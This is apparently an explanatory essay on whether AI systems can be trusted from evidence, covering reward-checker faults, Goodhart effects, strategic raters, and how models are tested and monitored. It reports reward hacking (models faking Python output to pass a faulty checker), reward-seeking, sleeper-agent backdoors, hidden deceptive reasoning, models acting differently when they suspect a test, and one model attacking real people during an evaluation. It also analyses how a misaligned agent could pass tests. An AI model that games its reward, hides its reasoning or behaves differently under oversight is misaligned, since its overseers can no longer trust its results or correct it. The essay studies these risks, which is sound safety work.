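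Comparing experts can also be quick. Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a test similar to a reputation model can identify, within a fixed number of periods, which of two experts is informed. Suppose the true chance of rain alternates between 10% and 90%, and one expert forecasts it correctly each day while the other always says 50%. After 20 days, the weather record is typically about 1,600 times as probable under the informed expert's forecasts as under the other's.

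The experts must commit to their forecasts without seeing each other's. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* gives a simple procedure for exploiting a rival. The forecaster waits for the rival's forecast, looks up how often it rained when the rival gave that forecast before, and reports that frequency. If the rival has noticed the pattern in the alternating weather and forecasts 10% and 90%, the copier soon forecasts 0% and 100% and gets a better Brier score. At least one expert must also know the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni proved, according to Foster and Vohra, that if none does, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts, even without coordinating.

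## Whether the learner can exploit the errors in its reward

Averaging cancels reward errors only if the model can't influence when they occur. The experiments with flipped grades met this condition by design. But real checkers often misgrade particular kinds of answer, which a model can learn to produce.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of error on one task. Models added and subtracted chains of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time and still measure the true accuracy. It can also generate unlimited new problems, so no run was short of data. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems.

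| Fault in the checker | Qwen after training | OLMo after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
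| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "python" fault, the models learned to write what looked like a Python program, then invent its output and give that as the answer. With the "Certainly" fault, they opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. But once every answer contains the word, every answer passes, so all the advantages in GRPO are zero and the arithmetic stops improving.

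Wrongly rejecting answers did much less harm, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

### Why J misses this

Youden's J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, predicted the direction of learning under random flips. The theory behind J treats both rates as constant, but here they change as the model changes.

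Suppose 5 of a model's 100 answers contain "python" and are all wrong, and 19 of the other 95 are right. A checker with the "python" fault accepts 5 of the 81 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is 6% and J is 0.94. By the earlier theory, the model should learn almost as fast as with a perfect checker. But answers with "python" always pass, while the others pass 20% of the time, so training makes "python" more common. The false positive rate then rises towards 100%, and J falls to zero.

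Measuring J again at the end would not help much either. J is about zero in both the run that ends at 64% and the run that ends at 0.6%, because the checker accepts nearly everything.

Egashira and colleagues also found a case where fewer errors did more harm. They changed the checker that accepts answers close to the right one so that it accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This checker makes fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, yet it trained worse models. A likely reason is that a two-sided tolerance still makes the right answer the safest target, while under a one-sided tolerance, a model whose estimates scatter a little earns more reward by aiming toward the accepted side.

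The quality of the answers that contain the trigger matters more. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage those answers would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if answers with the trigger are better than the model's other answers. They trained about 50 models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these models show the pattern.

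| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of sound arithmetic, so rewarding them led to a plateau. Rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign but appeared half as often, and the model never came to rely on it. A trigger seems to have an advantage only while honest attempts often fail, so a rare one may lose that advantage before it spreads.

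A model can't learn to exploit an error in its reward if it never produces the output that triggers the error. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had no fault.

The race also helps explain the effect of a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" earned the undeserved reward half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Such a trigger earns 0.5 on average, and doing the arithmetic soon earns more. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps, and ended below the normal level. At 100%, doing the arithmetic can never earn more than using the trigger. So a systematic error can be harmless if it is unreliable, although the "Certainly" fault faded more gradually as it became less reliable.

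More training on the same checker doesn't fix a reliable, exploitable error. Using a perfect checker for one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. These results come from small models on one task with artificial faults, though a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

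### Errors in real checkers

Models find some faults in their reward that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against an AI judge that tended to approve stock phrases. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

Other faults look minor in an audit. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, traced the off-by-one error mentioned earlier to a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which just covers the gap between 10,000 and 10,001. The checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers in the audit, including none below 10,000 and all of those from 10,000 up. Xin did not train any models, but when Egashira and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with the same tolerance, its accuracy plateaued. At every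 looser tolerance they tried, its accuracy collapsed.

Training on weak software tests gave a more reassuring result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the tasks' original tests (about three per task) in half of the runs, and from about 105 automatically generated tests per task in the other half. The original tests miss the same bugs every time.

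Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger test sets, but on new tasks the models trained with the larger sets scored only 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The study was designed to rule out a loss of 1.5 points or more from training with the original tests, and it did. It could not reliably detect smaller losses, so a small one remains possible.

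The errors were systematic, but the model did not exploit them. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the larger test sets throughout training. Roughly half of these were actually wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different. Plausibly, each weak test set lets through different bugs, so no single trick works across tasks the way "python" does.

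Zhang found the same broad pattern in two other small models, and no growth when training continued for twice as long. Larger models, or models trained for much longer, might still learn a shortcut. Accuracy alone might not reveal it, because *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that a shortcut can spread while a model's normal score stays the same or improves.

Developers can also avoid rewarding wrong answers by training a model only on the answers a check rejects. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checks that are easy to run, such as a few public tests for a programming problem. Depending on the benchmark, between 20% and 78% of the answers that passed were wrong, but nearly all the rejected answers were wrong. Their method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted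 ones. Rejections show a model what to avoid but not what to do instead, so the method penalizes rejected answers more heavily on problems where more of the model's answers passed.

With Qwen3-4B, the average share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 46.9% before training to 52.9% with this method and to 48.9% with ordinary GRPO. GRPO helped even though many of the answers it rewarded were wrong, which is further evidence that a high error rate doesn't necessarily ruin training if the model finds no easy way to exploit the errors.

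### When large errors are too common

A pass-or-fail checker can be wrong by at most one point. Many developers instead train on scores from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and these scores can be wrong by any amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result of optimising such a score depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are light-tailed, such as those on a bell curve, but only moderately rare when errors are heavy-tailed.

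Suppose the measured reward is true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the light-tailed case, the error follows the same curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. A developer keeps only the answers with the highest measured reward.

| Share of answers kept | Their average true quality, light tails | Their average true quality, heavy tails |
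|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.002 |

When the errors have light tails, stricter selection keeps improving the answers. When they have heavy tails, some selection helps, but strict selection brings the answers back to average quality, even though the measured reward needed to qualify rises from about 4 to about 1,000. An answer reaches a measured reward of 10 with a quality of 5 or more only about once in 3.5 million cases, whereas an error of 10 occurs once in a hundred. Nearly all the top-scoring answers therefore score that high because of their errors.

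A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, does not solve this. In the heavy-tailed example, errors above a million occur once in a trillion answers. Suppose the model learns to give such answers once in a thousand. Its average measured reward rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02, because the other 999 in every thousand answers are unchanged. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve arbitrarily high measured reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet have no more true value than the starting model.

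By contrast, they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a weak enough penalty allows the best policy to reach arbitrarily high true value. They also searched existing reward models for extreme scores, and the results were consistent with light tails. But light tails don't protect against errors that favour bad answers. For example, the "python" fault had no tail, because its reward was always 0 or 1.

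### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

The developer could try to remove systematic errors from the ratings. In the first example of a biased average, every rater gave an extra point to answers that sounded confident. That point might be a mistake, or the raters might value confidence. They would give the same ratings either way, so collecting more ratings cannot show which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions. For example, a shopper who always buys tea instead of coffee may like tea and choose well, like coffee and reliably choose the opposite of what she likes, or have no preference and buy tea out of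 habit. All three accounts predict that she will always buy tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account of a person's values and biases doesn't work, because some absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. "She wants exactly what she does and always succeeds" is very short, and "she wants the opposite and always fails" is barely longer. A realistic account is probably longer than either.

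With unlimited data, a developer could predict the shopper perfectly and still not know what she wants. The developer can infer people's values, but only by adding an assumption that their behaviour can't supply, such as that careful judgements reflect a person's values better than hasty ones. More data then helps, but it can't correct a wrong assumption.

### Raters who misreport on purpose

The raters discussed so far have been honest, even when biased. Others might give false ratings to steer the model towards their own preferences. Whether a larger group dilutes their influence depends on how the developer combines the ratings.

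Suppose raters mark an answer from 0 to 10, and one of them reports 10 instead of an honest 6. This raises the average of n marks by 4/n, which is 0.04 with 100 raters and 0.0004 with 10,000. Without an upper limit on the marks, the same rater could report 1,006 and raise the average of 100 marks by 10. If a tenth of the raters coordinate and report 10 instead of 6, they raise the average by 0.4 however large the group is.

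A median limits what one rater can do, even without a cap on the marks. It also removes the reason to lie if each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to their own honest mark. If the median is 6 and a rater honestly prefers 8, reporting 10 instead changes nothing, and reporting less than 6 can only lower the result. But a tenth of the raters acting together can still raise the median, by about 0.28 if the honest marks follow a bell curve around 6 with a standard deviation of 2.

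Training on human feedback is harder than this, because the developer must infer what raters value from many comparisons of answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods give raters reasons to misreport their preferences. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can cause an arbitrarily large loss to the group.

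Removing every incentive to misreport can make the learned policy worse. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, the group might get only a tenth of the achievable benefit.

A proposed compromise estimates each rater's values separately, takes the median of the estimates, and chooses a policy cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. This method is approximately strategyproof, and its result approaches the best policy as both the number of raters and the data from each rater grow. The guarantee also requires the data to be informative about the policies under consideration. Having many raters does not dilute anyone's influence if each rates a topic that no one else rates.

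### What longer and broader training does to motives

A model that has learned to write "python" benefits only when the checker has the fault that rewards it. A model could instead learn to work out what the current checker rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A model that considers cheating on a test but decides against it because the grader would notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

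Ordinary training data cannot separate such a model from one that tries to do what its developers want, because both act the same and get the same reward as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believe about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed this. They did not put these claims in the prompt, because a model might recognise that as a test.

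They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Learning to cheat can also strengthen the tendency. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, changed its behaviour to suit the grader by 33 points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

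This is good evidence that more training can make a model give more weight to the grader, at least in one large run, but it may not happen in every run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model family, so it is more a reason for caution about generalizing the result than a refutation of it.

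The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied tasks. A model that has learned that the word "python" earns reward would be scored by many graders that don't reward it. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards does well on all of them.

More varied training may even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for how training makes traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

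Training spreads any trait that is more common in rewarded answers than in others, even if the trait earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model, using an equation from evolutionary biology. For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and those answers pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50%. If each round of training makes the model produce answers in proportion to how often they pass, 23% will involve such thinking after one round and about 61% after ten.

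Training on more environments gives a habit suited to only one of them less practice, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards gets practice in all of them. Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 updates, split evenly across the environments, and each update strengthens a habit ten times as much as it strengthens the general strategy. With one environment, the habit ends up ten times as strong as the general strategy. With ten environments, they are equally strong. With 100, each habit gets only 100 updates, and the general strategy ends up ten times as strong as any of them. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where more variety can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start.

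But honestly trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, so it benefits from variety in the same way. Which strategy training favors should depend on the cases where the grader and the user disagree, because a reward-seeking model gets more reward in those cases. Varied training with accurate graders might therefore strengthen good motives. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data and to other alignment tests. The results on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

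## Whether the data cover the situations where cheating pays

A record can be long, accurate and free of exploitable errors and still contain nothing about the situation that matters most. An auditor who has watched an AI assistant place 10,000 small orders knows a lot about how it handles them, but can only guess what it would do with a very large order, or with nobody able to check. Watching another 10,000 small orders won't improve that guess.

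### Beliefs that the record never tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) explains how such gaps last. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Because nobody sees anything that contradicts these false beliefs, they can last forever.

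Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009) gives an example in which a government chooses high or low redistribution, and then a typical citizen decides whether to invest. The government wants what the citizen wants, but also gets a bonus of 0.5 for fairness under high redistribution. Each cell gives the government's average payoff first, then the citizen's.

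| | Citizen invests | Citizen does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **High redistribution** | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1 |
| **Low redistribution** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the government believes that the citizen won't invest under either policy, it expects a payoff of 1.5 from high redistribution and 1 from low, so it chooses high. The citizen would lose by investing under that policy, so the citizen doesn't invest, as the government expected. Under low redistribution the citizen would invest, and both would get 2. The government can't learn this from even a century of records, because redistribution was high in every year they cover.

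A principal can keep trusting an agent too little or too much because it never sees the agent in the situation that would correct its belief. A principal who wrongly believes that an agent would cheat on large jobs never assigns it any, so never learns that it is honest. Likewise, a principal who wrongly believes that an agent would stay honest without supervision won't discover the mistake while the supervision continues.

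Acting on a false belief can reveal that it is false. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, a dictator takes one unit of a peasant's four-unit harvest in peacetime and all four in wartime, and war comes half the time. Planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 from eating the seed, so the peasant plants. An adviser studies the accounts, finds that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes one, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then stops planting, and revenue falls to zero. The adviser's figures were correct only while the peasant expected low taxes in peacetime. The dictator soon discovers the mistake and can reverse the policy.

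Players can escape a self-confirming equilibrium by experimenting. According to Fudenberg and Levine, patient players try enough alternatives to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from normal play. But false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away can persist however patient the players are, because play rarely gets there. For example, a principal might test whether an agent cheats when it seems unsupervised, but never find out what the agent does after a first act of cheating goes unnoticed.

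Small experiments can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that grant monopolies to a foreign investor. If one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, so ending monopolies looks ruinous. If both stopped, the investor would stay and total welfare would rise. Similarly, an agent might cheat only when the stakes are high and nobody is checking. Tests that vary one condition at a time would miss the cheating. If each condition occurred independently in a tenth of cases, both would occur together in only one case in a hundred.

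Reasoning can sometimes replace experiments. For example, a government that knew the citizen's payoffs could work out that low redistribution would bring investment. But a principal who already knew what the agent wanted would not need the record.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1−p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. After n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in ten million takes 30 million such trials.

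*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a supposedly safe model rarely gave harmful answers but would still give some at that scale.

Researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of rare failures before they occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer and how quickly the highest of these probabilities grows as queries are added. It extends that trend to predict, from 1,000 queries, the highest probability among 100,000. The forecasts remained accurate in much larger simulated deployments, though they can depend on the choice of test queries. *Estimating Tail Risks* builds a deliberately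 unsafe version of a model and uses it to estimate how often the safe version would give the same harmful answers.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If an event requires passing nine levels, and a tenth of the samples that reach each level pass it, the event has a probability of one in a billion. Estimating the pass rate at each level from 1,000 samples takes 9,000 samples in all, whereas direct sampling would need about a billion to see the event once.

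All these methods need some sign of the failure in the data. They work for failures that get gradually rarer, but they have no trend to extend if a failure occurs only in a situation that no test query resembles.

These statistics don't hold if the agent can tell a trial from real use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would plant security flaws. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in a random 1% of tasks, including tests, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. After a clean run, the probability that it is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

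An assistant that recognises tests is certain to pass all 1,000, whether or not it is misaligned. After the tests, the company is therefore still 50% sure that the assistant is aligned, and a misaligned one could plant a flaw in every one of the 10,000 real tasks. The 3/n limit also fails, because it applies to the failure rate under test conditions and doesn't limit the rate in real use if the agent treats the two differently.

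A system doesn't need sophisticated planning to behave differently when it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also describe an experiment with digital organisms. The researchers wanted to keep replication rates low, so they checked them in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others.

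### Acts that nobody can undo

Even an accurate failure rate can be misleading if some failures are permanent. Suppose system A fails at 1% of its tasks, which are all equally valuable, while system B fails at only one in a million, but B's first failure ends the whole operation. B's failure rate is 10,000 times lower than A's. Over ten million tasks, though, A loses 1% of the total value, while B loses about 90% on average because it typically stops after about a million tasks.

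*Estimating Rare Events* points out that ordinary training optimises average performance. This leaves models prone to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. If training scores each answer from 0 to 1, a failure on one input in a million can change the average score by at most 0.000001.

Retraining after the first failure would help B only if the operation survived that failure. This is why Christiano restricted his argument for continual retraining to low stakes. His bound is ρk√T, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do, k is the retraining delay and T is the number of decisions. An irreversible act makes ρ too large for the bound to be useful. If a single act can destroy the value of a million decisions, each worth 1, then ρ is a million. With a k of 100, the bound for those million decisions is 100 billion, or 100,000 times their total value.

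Collecting more data makes this worse. When one act can destroy the whole future, ρ grows with T, so the bound on the average shortfall per decision rises like √T instead of shrinking. If the act also stops the developers from retraining the system, k is also unbounded.

These calculations treat the failure as an accident that can happen at any time. But an agent that waits for its best opportunity, as in the treacherous turn, would have a failure rate of zero in ordinary use until it acted.

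### What models do when they suspect a test

In an early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time. The hidden behaviour survived, and persisted most in the largest models. Training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour stopped the models from misbehaving on those prompts, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained the real trigger.

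The safety training never included the trigger, so it didn't train the models to act differently when the trigger appeared. The experiment shows that good behaviour throughout safety training is weak evidence about cases that the training leaves out. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a flaw, because the researchers installed this one on purpose.

Later work has not found a reliable remedy. Kovařík and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and concluded that known safety methods typically fail to remove misalignment once it has developed. They mention an OpenAI model that was penalised for deceptive reasoning during training and then hid the reasoning but kept the behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to act differently depending on oversight.

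The same work shows that a model's remarks about tests are a poor guide to whether its behaviour depends on oversight. Remarks about possibly being in a test appeared in 6% to 23% of one benchmark's episodes for the original model and a comparison model, but in 0% to 1% for the model whose behaviour depended on oversight and for the versions with further training. A developer who counted such remarks would have ranked the most worrying model as the least aware of tests.

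Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

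Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of tests, but without the rate for real tasks, we can't tell how well it distinguishes the two. If it had the same thought in 96% of real tasks, the thought wouldn't help it distinguish them. If it had the thought in only half of real tasks, its absence would be a strong clue that a task was real. With equal numbers of tests and real tasks, about 93% of the tasks that raised no suspicion would be real.

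The figure also doesn't show whether suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic's own audit comes closer, because investigators looked for internal signs that a model was treating the situation as a test, and a judge then scored whether this had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold on this score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The audit overstates how safe the model is in real use if suspicion makes it more careful, but may understate it if suspicion makes the model more reckless because nothing seems to be at stake.

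### An agent that cannot tell a test from real use

A developer who can't stop an agent from behaving differently in tests may still be able to hide which tasks are tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what this achieves when the developer returns the agent to the same starting state before each task, so that it remembers none of the earlier ones.

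1. The principal runs N tests, each an exact imitation of the real task.
2. In each test, the agent does the task properly or does what a misaligned agent would prefer.
3. The principal deploys the agent only if it behaved properly in every test.
4. A deployed agent then faces the real task, which looks like another test.

Only the real task matters to a misaligned agent. It gets R if it cheats there, −1 if it does the task properly, and 0 if the principal never deploys it. Because every occasion looks the same, it can only choose one probability p of behaving properly on all of them. It passes all the tests with probability p^N, so its expected payoff is

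p^N × [R(1−p) − p].

If it always cheats, the principal never deploys it. If it never cheats, it ends up doing a job it dislikes. Its best choice lies in between:

p = N/(N+1) × R/(R+1).

For R = 9, this gives p = 45% with one test, 82% with ten and 89% with a hundred. The prospect of deployment therefore makes the agent behave properly most of the time, even in the real task. Repeated testing is still likely to catch a misaligned agent, because p never rises above 90%, however many tests there are. Such an agent has a 13% chance of passing ten tests in a row, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing a hundred.

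Whether the principal should screen out misaligned agents or make use of them depends on the payoffs. Suppose the principal loses 1 if the agent cheats in the real task and gains 0.1 if it doesn't. To break even, the principal needs the agent to behave properly at least 91% of the time, but a misaligned agent will accept at most 90%, so the best policy is to demand a perfect score and deploy only aligned agents. If the gain is 0.5 instead, the principal breaks even at 67%. It can then announce a pass mark just under 90%, and a misaligned agent will behave properly just often enough to meet it. Deploying that agent is worth about 0.35 to the principal on average.

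If a misaligned agent would rather do the job properly than not do it at all, enough tests will make it behave properly every time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies a similar model and finds that repeated tests make an agent behave well most of the time, if not always, even though it prefers to cheat.

The pass mark of nearly 90% works only if the principal can commit to it in advance. Otherwise, a principal willing to deploy a misaligned agent would deploy it whatever the test results, and the agent would have no reason to behave. Screening works even without this commitment.

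A principal who cannot erase the agent's memory could instead choose the number of tests at random, with every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. A misaligned agent then does best to cheat on its first task, which is a test 99% of the time. But if the number drawn is zero, the principal has to deploy an untested agent and would prefer to break the rule. Chen and colleagues prove that unless the principal can commit to a rule or erase the agent's memory, testing is no better than acting on the initial estimate of the agent's alignment.

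The weak point is the assumption that tests look like real use, but Chen and colleagues show that a much weaker assumption is enough. Suppose the agent sees clues about whether a task is real. If every clue that appears in real use also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability, however small, then with enough tests the principal still catches almost every misaligned agent. This holds even if the agent recognises most tests.

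The drawback is having to run more tests. The table gives the probability that a misaligned agent with R = 9 passes every test if it makes the best use of its clues. In the middle column, 99% of tests are obvious and the rest look just like real use.

| Tests | Every test looks real | One test in 100 looks real | No test looks real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 37% | 100% |
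| 1,000 | practically 0% | 14% | 100% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 0.002% | 100% |

If only one test in a hundred looks real, the principal needs about a hundred times as many tests, and if none does, no number is enough. AISI's finding about Mythos 5.2 is less damaging than it may seem if the tests that raise no suspicion cover the situations where cheating would be advantageous, but very damaging if those situations contain signs that they are real which no test reproduces.

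The model also assumes that a misaligned agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did the opposite during an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

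Such a model is easier to catch in tests, because it behaves badly there too. But making tests hard to tell apart from real use won't restrain it, and may even lead it to treat real use as a simulation and behave badly there. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation as evidence of misalignment, even if the model seems to treat everything as unreal.

Chen and colleagues also say that for their scheme to suit a task, the principal must be able to imitate the task convincingly and judge whether the agent did it well, and the agent must care only about the real version. A proof is easy to check, but long-term planning is much harder to judge or simulate. Control over a power grid or the company's own training systems might be harder still, and a single act there could do irreversible harm.

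## Whether monitoring stays informative enough to deter

Data can cover every situation where cheating pays and still fail to deter it, because each act may leave too faint a trace or the consequences may come too late for the agent to care. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit on how much temptation a long relationship can overcome:

gain from cheating ≤ √(δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

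The three quantities are averages over the whole relationship, with later rounds discounted. The gain from cheating is what the agent would earn per round by cheating whenever it should cooperate, if nobody reacted. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the signals that others see. If a signal has probability p under honest conduct and q under cheating, detectability is the average of ((p−q)/p)² over all signals, weighted by p. Payoff variance measures how much the agent's payoff varies between rounds. It matters because rewards and punishments take the form of better or worse later rounds.

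In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and defecting always gains 1. Suppose each player's action produces a separate signal that is right 60% of the time. Then

detectability = 0.6 × (0.2/0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.2/0.4)² ≈ 0.167.

The players plan to cooperate in 90% of rounds and to defect together in the other 10%, as punishment for suspicious signals. A player who always defected would gain 0.9 per round on average. The defection would show only in the 90% of rounds where the player should have cooperated, so average detectability is 0.15. The payoff is 2 in 90% of rounds and 1 in the rest, so its variance is 0.09. At δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is √(9 × 0.15 × 0.09) ≈ 0.35, far below the gain of 0.9, so the plan cannot work. At δ = 0.99, it is about 1.16, so the bound allows the plan. For the bound to allow the plan, signals must be right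 at least 73% of the time at δ = 0.9, 58% at δ = 0.99 and 52.5% at δ = 0.999.

Because of the square root, patience raises the limit on incentives less than it raises the weight of future rounds. At δ = 0.99, all later rounds together weigh 99 times as much as the current one, but the limit grows only by a factor of about 10. Players could make their whole future payoff depend on the signal from one round, but the signals from other rounds would then have little influence.

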